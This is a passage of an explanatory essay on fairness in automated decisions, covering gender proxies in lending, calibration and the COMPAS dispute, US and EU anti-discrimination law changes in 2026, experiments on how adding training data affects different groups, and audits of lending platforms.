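Combinations are the hardest to notice. Suppose half of an app's users are women, and the phone data include three habits that 70% of women and 30% of men have. Someone who guesses a user's gender from one habit will be right 70% of the time. If the habits are otherwise unrelated, the probability that a user with all three is a woman is

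0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93.

With five such habits it is almost 99%. An engineer who checked the variables one at a time would find only a moderate link between each habit and gender.

The training program keeps any pattern that reduces the average penalty, whether or not the pattern relates to gender. If women repay better than men with the same income and job, habits that reveal gender will improve the predictions, and the program will give them weight. A lender that deletes the gender column and adds hundreds of phone variables may therefore have removed very little information about gender. For such a lender, the belief that more data is better conflicts with the belief that omitting gender makes the model fair.

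Removing the proxies as well is a popular remedy, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, but someone has to decide which variables are proxies. An applicant's job as a nurse may predict repayment both because nurses have steady pay and because most nurses are women. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a variable is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with a group. Nursing would not be a proxy under that definition, even though it reveals a good deal about gender. A stricter developer could delete everything related to gender, but that would remove income and occupation and probably make the predictions worse for everybody.

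### Unequal effects without using gender

A system that does not use gender can still affect men and women differently. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral policy that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. The argument for omitting protected attributes addresses only disparate treatment.

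Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than $300 a month. It chose this rule without considering gender, but the rule excludes 50% of women and 20% of men. If income predicts repayment well and no other measure does, the lender has a reasonable defence. The defence is weaker if a record of past repayments would predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer women. Checking that the data omits gender does not show which of these cases applies.

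A model that omits gender can also be wrong about a whole group. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans. Both groups have the same spread of incomes, jobs and phone habits, and none of these variables helps predict who will default. Fifty of the women (5%) and 100 of the men (10%) would default. Nothing in the records distinguishes women from men, so the model has no proxies for gender and can only predict the overall default rate, 7.5%, for everyone. If the lender's limit is 7%, it refuses all 2,000 people, including 950 women who would have repaid, even though the women's default rate as a group is below the limit.

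More examples would only narrow the margin of error around the 7.5%, from about 1.2 percentage points with 2,000 people to about 0.04 with two million.

If the lender raised its limit to 8%, it would accept everyone, but women would still pay for defaults that men are more likely to cause, through an interest rate that covers a 7.5% risk. Comparing approval rates wouldn't reveal the problem under either limit, because the app treats both groups identically. The lender would have to compare its predictions with actual repayments separately for men and women.

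Giving the model gender would correct its predictions to 5% for every woman and 10% for every man. With the 7% limit, the lender would then accept all the women and refuse all the men. But 900 of those men would have repaid, and the lender would be turning them away because of what other men do. Using gender therefore shifts the harm caused by the missing information from women to men. A better solution is a new variable that explains why some people default, such as a record of earlier repayments.

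### Calibration

A lender might accept all this and reply, like John in Smith's interviews, that a fair system is simply an accurate one. Calibration is the usual way to make this idea precise. It means that predicted risks match observed rates. If a model gives 200 people a 10% risk of default, about 20 of them should default.

The blind model in the example is calibrated overall, because 150 of the 2,000 people it scored at 7.5% would default. It isn't calibrated within each group, since 5% of the women and 10% of the men with that score would default. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a gap like this gives people who use the score a reason to treat the groups differently. A loan officer who knows applicants' gender would have reason to favour a woman over a man with the same score, so a blind score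 can encourage the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

Researchers have also found this problem in practice, measuring miscalibrated credit scores at working lenders. Similarly, in criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) cites early findings that two American tools for predicting reoffending had predictive bias by gender but not by race. One of the cited papers has the phrase "the cost of treating women like men" in its title.

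Calibration within groups is a reasonable requirement, but a crude system can meet it. The lender that gave every woman 5% and every man 10% would be perfectly calibrated for both groups while using no information about individuals except their gender.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about calibration concerns COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire doesn't ask about race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years, and concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

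Chouldechova analysed the same data and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants high-risk (the false positive rates). Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk (the false negative rates). Both kinds of mistake made Black defendants look more dangerous relative to white defendants.

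Defenders of COMPAS answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova's figures also support this claim, since they imply that among defendants labelled high-risk, about 62% of Black defendants and about 59% of white defendants reoffended.

So both sides had their facts roughly right. In these data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ like this, a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups can't also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

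| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 350 | 280 |
| Labelled high-risk and don't reoffend | 150 | 120 |
| High-risk labels that prove correct | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |

In each group, the tool labels 70% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 70% of its high-risk labels are correct. But group A has more reoffenders, so the tool labels more people there high-risk, including more who don't reoffend. It wrongly labels 150 of the 500 people in group A who don't reoffend, compared with 120 of the 600 in group B.

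Chouldechova's formula describes the same calculation for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate, and PPV the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for two groups with different reoffending rates (*p*), its false positive rates (FPR) for them must differ. A developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 20% by labeling fewer of its members high-risk. But if 70% of those labels were still correct, the tool would miss 53% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 30% of group B's.

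Chouldechova calls the error gaps in COMPAS a direct consequence of using a calibrated tool on groups with different base rates. This explains why a gap exists, but the formula doesn't determine its size. If the high-risk label had been equally reliable for both groups and the false negative rates had also been equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was about twice as high. The rest of the difference reflects how the program's scores and cut-off divided the errors between the groups.

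### A more general result

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores that haven't yet been turned into labels. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of a group's members who won't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who will. The average for the whole group is then *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*. Calibration means that this average must also equal the base rate, so

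*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, which gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

If the other two conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, and so is the right-hand side. Their base rates must therefore be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the last step would divide by zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Better variables can therefore ease the conflict by making the scores more accurate.

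The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's private estimates, so it is no reason to prefer people to machines. It also applies whether or not the system has data on people's group membership, and the scoring rules in Kleinberg and colleagues' model don't use that data.

Neither paper settles which condition matters most, and the answer may depend on what happens to people with high scores. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. By Chouldechova's method, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about 2.6 months more (12 × (0.45 − 0.23)) than white defendants who would not have reoffended. False positive rates are then hard to ignore. But some courts use scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, where a false positive means someone receives support they didn't need.

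Calibration also can't detect the problem Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied, which is that the records show arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. People who believe that an accurate system is a fair one are assuming that the label is right and that everyone agrees which kind of accuracy to equalise.

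### The case for blindness

Omitting gender or race from a model makes deliberate discrimination harder. If a model has no gender variable, a manager who wants to turn away women can't do it by adjusting how the model treats gender. The manager could choose other variables that work against women, but this takes more effort and may leave evidence. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says that this approach, called unawareness, reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient.

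It is also easy to check whether a model omits gender or race, because an inspector only has to read its list of variables. Checking error rates is harder because it requires data on outcomes, a record of each person's group, and a choice between measures that can't all be equal across groups.

Finally, blindness matches a common idea of equal treatment, that two people with the same file should get the same answer. In the example of the 2,000 applicants, only the blind model meets this standard. Many people would object to being refused a loan because other men had defaulted, even if the statistics were accurate. Someone who holds this view can accept the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues and still prefer a blind model.

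These are good reasons to keep gender out of the decision, but not out of the company's records. A lender that records gender but withholds it from the model keeps most of what people like about gender-blind decisions and can still find out whether it is overcharging women.

Companies that have no such records sometimes guess, as the hiring-software team that built the "SETHtimator" did. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a system can be fair with respect to a guessed attribute and unfair with respect to the real one. Suppose software guesses gender correctly for 80% of 1,000 women and 80% of 1,000 men, and a lender approves 60% of the people labeled women and 60% of those labeled men. If the lender approved all 200 men labeled women and refused all 200 women labeled men, it would have approved 800 of the actual men and only 400 of the actual women. Real cases are rarely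 so extreme, but a lender that saw equal approval rates for the guessed genders would be wrongly reassured.

### Algorithms and human judgement

Any criticism of an algorithm raises the question of what would replace it. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which data-driven risk tools tend to be more accurate than professionals' judgement, as well as studies of racial bias in human decisions. She concludes that courts should test the tools for the specific harms they could cause rather than abandon them because of bad headlines.

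Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A loan officer who refuses a woman may give a false reason or may not know the real one, and no one can rerun the meeting with a male applicant. But an investigator can run a program thousands of times with altered applications, and can examine the choices people made in building it: which outcome it predicts, which variables it can use, and which past cases it learned from.

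This is a strong argument against assuming that human decisions are safer. The algorithm's advantage here is that outsiders can examine it, whereas people usually trust algorithms because they believe they are neutral, which suggests there is nothing to examine. But Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein say that this benefit requires rules that make companies keep and disclose the data and the design. If a company treats both as trade secrets, an investigator can learn little more from it than from the loan officer.

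Changing only an applicant's gender, as with the matched pairs in the Columbia experiment, can't reveal gender bias in a model that doesn't use gender as an input, so the investigator also needs the applicants' real genders and outcomes.

### US law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination by sex and marital status in American lending since the 1970s, and Congress added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, lets a credit-scoring system use age as a variable as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone. The system can't use any other protected attribute. Adding gender to correct the blind model would therefore be illegal, even though the correction helps women.

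US lenders also generally can't ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a guide from a US bank regulator. There are exceptions for data that the law requires for monitoring and for data that a lender collects to test itself. The Federal Reserve created the self-test exception in 2003, when it kept the general ban for loans other than mortgages. An American lender therefore overstates the obstacle if it says the law prevents it from checking its results by gender. Small-business lenders will have to collect more data under a revised rule from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, but not until January 2028.

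The bigger change came in April 2026, when CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. For almost fifty years, a neutral policy could break the law under this test if it had an unjustified discriminatory effect. Proxy variables are now illegal under the regulation only if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which had been another way of reaching excluded groups.

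The official commentary on the regulation says that credit-scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. It also used to warn that neutral factors in such systems could fail the effects test, but the CFPB deleted that warning. The remaining sentence covers only disparate treatment, and on that point it is mostly correct. However, a lender could easily read it as official support for the belief that algorithms are neutral.

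The CFPB's main argument is that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and contains no language about effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, and many critics cited the act's history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB also argues that liability for effects may push lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing their policies.

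Mortgage lenders make a similar argument against New Jersey, which adopted its own disparate-impact rule in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association says that making race-conscious choices is the surest way to avoid liability under the rule, and that federal law forbids such choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

They are right that a lender can't reduce an unequal effect without knowing about it. But using gender to score an applicant is different from using it to choose between two models. If two models predict repayment equally well and one refuses fewer women who would have repaid, a lender could choose that one and still score each applicant without knowing their gender. Supporters of disparate-impact law see this as good practice. The CFPB worries that lenders will also reject policies for helping one group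 more than another, even when those policies would have expanded credit overall.

The courts haven't settled the matter. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued the CFPB in May 2026, but they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects written arguments to continue until January 2027 and appeals to follow. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second case in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows them.

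### European law

The European Union has moved towards letting companies use sensitive data to look for bias. Its data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. The National Law Review lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health as examples. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception to this restriction for providers of high-risk systems, which include many credit-scoring systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems and companies that provide or deploy other AI systems.

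A company can use the data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must record why it needed the data, secure them, control who sees them, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

For most systems, the article gives permission but doesn't require testing. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias and correct it, but the 2026 changes postponed the rules for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Sex isn't one of the special categories, so a European lender wouldn't need Article 4a to check whether its blind model overstates women's risk, though ordinary data protection rules would still apply.

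## Experiments that enlarge the training data

More examples should make a system more accurate if they come from the people it will serve and are labeled correctly. But developers who need more data often have to get it from a different source, such as another hospital or a less selective scrape of the web, so the new data differs from the original. Researchers have used hospital records and captioned images to measure how this affects different groups. The evidence on language models is less direct.

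### Borrowing patients from other hospitals

A hospital that wants to predict which intensive-care patients will die may have records of only a few thousand past patients to learn from. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Judy Hanwen Shen, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Irene Chen tested whether adding records from other hospitals would help. They took twelve American hospitals from a public database and used 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

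Adding patients from hospital 443 to the training data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At hospital 199, a model trained on local patients scored 0.842. Adding the three hospitals with the most similar records raised the score to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

Shen, Raji and Chen attribute the losses to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the examples a model learns from and the cases it is used on. Suppose doctors at hospital A order a blood test only when they are already worried about a patient, and 20% of tested patients die. Hospital B tests almost everyone, and 4% of tested patients die. From 300 of its own tested patients, A would estimate the risk at 20%, give or take about 5 points. If it adds 900 tested patients from B, the estimate becomes (60 + 36)/1,200, or 8%, give or take less than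 2 points. The new records reduce the variance but introduce a large statistical bias, and borrowed data helps only when the first effect is bigger than the second.

Real hospitals can differ a lot. At hospital 73, 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5–10% at the others. To measure how similar two hospitals were, the researchers trained a second program to tell their records apart. The more easily it could do so, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, although the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict how well the model would perform.

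The effects on groups of patients were more erratic. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered it from 75% to 50%, even though the overall AUC improved. Shen, Raji and Chen suspect that small samples are the cause. About 96% of hospital 199's patients were white, so a typical sample of 400 would include about seven Black patients. If the worst-served group had eight people, two extra mistakes would account for the drop.

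Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used data from the same hospitals, adding 1,000 outside patients to 1,000 local ones. On average, the best source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, the median source raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Some of this spread is probably luck, since a dozen noisy results would differ even if every source were equally useful. Adding more local patients generally helped, but it sometimes made predictions worse for a minority group.

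### From 400 million pictures to two billion

The best-known evidence that more data can make a system less fair comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that collects pictures and their descriptions from the web. LAION-400M contains about 400 million picture-text pairs, and LAION-2B, a later English-language collection, contains more than two billion. Developers use such collections to train models like CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture.

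Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran hate-speech software on 3.2 million texts from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one. It flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second. They described this as an increase of about 12%, a cautious estimate of the relative change. The larger collection had about one extra flagged text in every 2,200.

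A bigger random sample of the same web pages would contain more hateful texts but the same share of them, so size alone can't explain a higher rate. Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web, and note that it had loosened its filter. LAION used CLIP to score how well each text matched its picture and discarded pairs below a minimum score, which it had lowered from 0.30 to 0.28.

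Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, examined what models learned from the two collections. They showed 14 CLIP models 597 studio portraits of consenting participants, all wearing the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to choose one of eight captions for each face: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. The table shows how often three model designs chose "criminal" for men.

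| Model design | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | White men, 400M | White men, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

When trained on the larger collection, the large model labeled far more Black men as criminals, while the small models labeled fewer. But the gap between Black and white men grew both in the large model, from 4 points to 16, and in one of the small ones, from 10 to 46. Whether that small model became fairer depends on whether fairness is measured by how often it labeled people as criminals or by the difference between groups.

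The large model's results for Black men also changed less than they appear to. After training on LAION-400M, it had already labelled most of them "suspicious person". The share labelled "criminal" rose by about as much as the share labelled "suspicious person" fell, and the share labelled "human being" hardly changed. For white women, however, the share labelled "human being" fell by 56 points, a clear deterioration.

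"Human being" was the only caption on the list that wasn't insulting, and hardly anyone describes a portrait that way on the web. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different captions could reverse the results. They also couldn't control training settings such as the number of passes through the data. The models' file names suggest that the large model saw about 32 billion examples in training on LAION-2B and about 13 billion on LAION-400M. The filter differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more pictures.

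An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reported that the share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21% to 41%, the same figures as for the large model in 2024. The small models' results should have made people more careful about generalising, but a Mozilla Foundation press release (2024) began with the unqualified claim that larger training sets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals.

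The content that pictures appear with may matter more than the number of pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in the smaller collection. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A linear formula based on the content that appeared with men and with women predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, but it would be hard to explain if the models had not learned much of their bias from these pairings.

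More data can also make a model copy people's prejudices more closely. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets tended to show patterns of bias in their impressions of faces that were more like those of humans. A closer match is an improvement if the aim is to predict what people will think of a face, but a fault in a system that helps decide whom to hire.

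### One hundred billion pictures

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random samples of one billion and ten billion from them. They compared models that had each trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so a model given one billion pairs had trained on each pair about 100 times. The source, the filter and the amount of training stayed the same while the number of different pairs varied.

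These are some results for their largest model:

| Measure | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in naming objects in ImageNet pictures | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Error in guessing where photos of household items came from | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Error in matching pictures and captions, seven languages rare on the web | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Same error, more common languages | 43.1% | 41.8% |
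| Preference for "male" over "female" as a label for random pictures | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Training on ten times as much data made no significant difference on standard tests, which mostly reflect Western life, but it did help with pictures from a wider range of cultures and with rare languages. This is some of the best evidence for the belief that more data makes a system fairer, because the extra data helped groups that models usually work poorly for.

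Telugu, an Indian language, accounts for about 0.036% of the web pages in the data. A sample of ten billion pairs would include about 3.6 million in Telugu, and the full collection about 36 million. With the full collection, the largest model found the right Telugu caption for a picture 35% of the time, up from 27%. Māori accounts for only 0.001% of the pages, or about a million pairs in the full collection. Even with all of them, the model failed on Māori about 99% of the time.

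The extra data did not reduce gender bias. All three sizes of model still labeled about 85% of random pictures "male", and the largest associated men and women with different jobs, such as "manager" and "secretary", no less strongly. This is to be expected, because men make up about the same share of the pictures of managers in a random sample as in the full collection.

Wang and colleagues also say that more data narrowed the gaps in accuracy between regions and between rich and poor households. The evidence for households is weak, because the gap shrank by about one point in two models and grew by 0.6 points in the third. The gaps between regions narrowed in all three models, but in the smallest this was partly because accuracy for Europe fell by 0.7 points, while accuracy for Africa rose by 0.4.

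### What filtering and rebalancing did

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of filtering on sets of five billion English image-text pairs. One set was a random sample, and the others contained pairs that either CLIP or a second program had scored as good matches. The CLIP filter reduced the average error on Western tests from 23.2% to 22.1%, but raised it on tests of cultural diversity from 49.5% to 55.0%. The second filter raised the error on the cultural tests to 61.8%.

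The damage from the CLIP filter was about twice as large as the benefit of extra data. For a model of the same size, going from ten billion to 100 billion unfiltered pairs had reduced the error on cultural tests by 2.7 points. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in language and length of training. Still, a company could collect ten times as much data and then lose its gains for less represented cultures by keeping only the "best" of it. Filters for text, such as the one Hugging Face used for FineWeb, may have a similar risk, since no one can tell from better scores on school-style tests whose writing the filter removed.

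The CLIP filter did reduce gender bias. Models trained on the random sample assigned the label "male" to 81% of random pictures, compared with 64% after CLIP filtering and 86% after the other filter. A developer would therefore choose the CLIP filter if they measured only gender bias, but reject it if they measured only cultural coverage.

Wang and colleagues also showed the model the rare languages more often, so that each made up 1% of the training examples. This is the same remedy as counting each woman's record more than once in a lender's data. With ten billion pairs, it reduced the average error for the rare languages from 77.1% to 72.0%, while the error for common languages rose by less than a percentage point. Using all 100 billion pairs without rebalancing reduced the rare-language error only to 75.0%.

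### Stereotypes in language models

Researchers outside the big companies can't run this kind of experiment on the leading language models. Each new model differs from the previous one in size and later training as well as data, and the companies publish few details. In later training, developers teach a model which answers people prefer. This may stop the model from stating a stereotype but leave the association it learned from text, so researchers test for open and hidden bias separately.

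*A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, with BERT, a much smaller model from 2018. On one test, GPT-3.5 chose the racial stereotype 82% of the time and BERT only 9%. But BERT looked less prejudiced largely because it was worse at the task, picking an irrelevant answer about 74% of the time across the test.

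More recent results are mixed. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a social group with questions that only hint at it through typical characteristics. It found less hidden bias in closed commercial models than in models anyone can download. It also cites 2024 research in which newer or larger models did not reliably show less hidden bias.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a Dutch street language that mixes in words from immigrant languages. When asked to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with people's names, all seven tended to match Straattaal with names that suggest a migration background. The tendency was weakest in Qwen3-30B and strongest in larger, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from late 2025. Naming the language varieties and ethnic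 groups openly strengthened the tendency, so these models' later training had not taught them to avoid the association when it was explicit.

Larger models may simply reflect more accurately who speaks Straattaal. An accurate association is not unfair in itself, but it could become unfair if the model gave a job applicant a lower score for using the language. A word-matching test can't show whether the model would do this.

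*The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that hidden political stereotypes were sometimes stronger than open ones and sometimes weaker. GPT-4.1-mini placed Czech speakers further to the economic right in the hidden test than in the open one (0.49 against 0.26 on the study's scale), while Llama 4 placed Italian speakers less far to the right in the hidden test (0.27 against 0.38). *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some hidden bias, without any change in the amount of training data.

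There is little reason to think that language models lose their stereotypes as they grow, but these studies don't show that extra data makes the stereotypes worse. Testing that would require training copies of the same model on different amounts of text, then testing each copy before and after identical further training.

### Predicting whether more data will help

A developer would like to know which data to add before paying for it. In the hospital experiments, Tan and colleagues found that neither the number of patients a source added from a neglected group nor the group's share of the combined data reliably predicted whether accuracy for that group would improve. Choosing sources with similar patients didn't reliably help either.

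The best predictor was whether the new data brought the model's predicted death rate for a group closer to the real one. This is partly arithmetic, because if 5% of a group die and the model predicts that 12% will, at least 7% of its predictions must be wrong. A hospital also can't check whether the predicted rate gets closer until it has trained a model with the new data.

Accuracy is a questionable goal here because most patients survive. New data could improve a group's accuracy by making the model stop raising some alarms, including some that doctors needed.

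Counting examples would have worked much better for Telugu speakers, because the new captions came from the same source as the old ones and the model still had too few of them. It would not have worked for the association between men and managers. There, the developer would need to change the mix of examples or the filter, then check that the change hadn't harmed another group.

Checking whether added records helped a group also requires data. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within two points either way, a hospital needs roughly 860 test patients from that group. The hospitals in these experiments had 400 test patients in total. In a second database that Tan and colleagues used, one of the largest changes was a 4.2-point fall in accuracy for Black urgent-care patients, but there were only 17 of them. A hospital with too few Black patients to train a good model will usually also have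 too few to tell whether borrowed records improved the model. It could set aside more of them for testing, but that would leave even fewer for training.

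## Audits of systems in use

Auditors study systems that already make decisions about people. They usually can't change the training data, so they compare how a system treats different groups and look for the cause of any differences. Audits of a lender, a health-care program and several face-analysis products all found serious errors. Collecting more examples seemed likely to help only with the face-analysis products.

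### What a lender's profits reveal

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 on a large US platform. The platform's software approves and prices loans without human involvement and doesn't use race or gender.

A group may pay higher interest because its members are more likely to default, so a difference in interest rates doesn't prove unfairness. A difference in default rates doesn't prove it either. Suppose a lender judges risk perfectly and accepts everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If most accepted women have a 2% chance and most accepted men a 9% chance, the men will default more often, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

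Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and expects 10% of borrowers to default, repaying nothing. It charges everyone 20% interest, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. If 8% of women and 12% of men default, the lender earns 10.4% on its loans to women and 5.6% on its loans to men. An unusually high profit on one group suggests that the lender overestimated that group's risk and charged its members too much.

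| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest rates. Black borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers, but the gap was too small to cover the difference in defaults.

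US rules limit asking applicants about race and gender, so the platform had no record of either. It estimated race from surnames and locations, and gender from first names. A borrower with an estimated 70% chance of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black borrower in the results. The platform could not estimate gender for 17% of borrowers. Wrong estimates mix the groups together, and Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that the true racial gaps may be larger than the measured ones.

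The researchers also checked other explanations for the gaps in profit. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but its targets were higher for Black borrowers and for men, so those loans should have earned more, not less. To test whether the gaps arose because men and Black borrowers shop around and accept only good offers, the researchers estimated profits as if everyone had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained.

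The remaining explanation was that the platform had misjudged risk. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. It was about right for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform's interest rates fit this pattern, since at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men.

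Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors but barely changed how well it ranked borrowers by risk overall. Its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen no reason to worry about either group. Training it on more loans of the same kind would not have removed the errors, because the model would still have lacked the information that distinguished the groups.

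### Who gains and who loses

The platform's errors caused women to pay more than their risk justified. The researchers estimate that including race and gender in the model would raise women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

Black borrowers mostly gained from the model's underestimating their risk. The corrected model would lower their approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. On a three-year loan of $8,700 at about 20%, the higher rate would add roughly $130 in interest. But some people who got loans because of the error went on to default, which can leave a borrower worse off than being refused.

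Leaving out protected attributes therefore harmed women and helped Black borrowers, both groups that the law protects. US law forbids the correction, but people could reasonably support or oppose it depending on whether they put more weight on fairer prices for women or more credit for Black borrowers.

Coots and colleagues wrote that the pricing gaps could themselves count as illegal disparate impact. That became less likely in 2026, when the federal regulator removed the effects test from its lending rules.

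Their test, like the loss ratio that Megan described to Smith, can't detect unfair refusals, and their audit covers only one platform. However, they cite other researchers who found that consumer credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers, and that scores in the subprime market overestimate it for women.

### New data and separate models in Mexico

Extra variables can help a lender assess people it knows little about. For *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (2024), Chioda, Gertler and colleagues worked with RappiCard Mexico, a credit-card company owned jointly by a bank and the delivery app Rappi. They trained a model on data from 123,042 cardholders who had no standard credit score when they applied.

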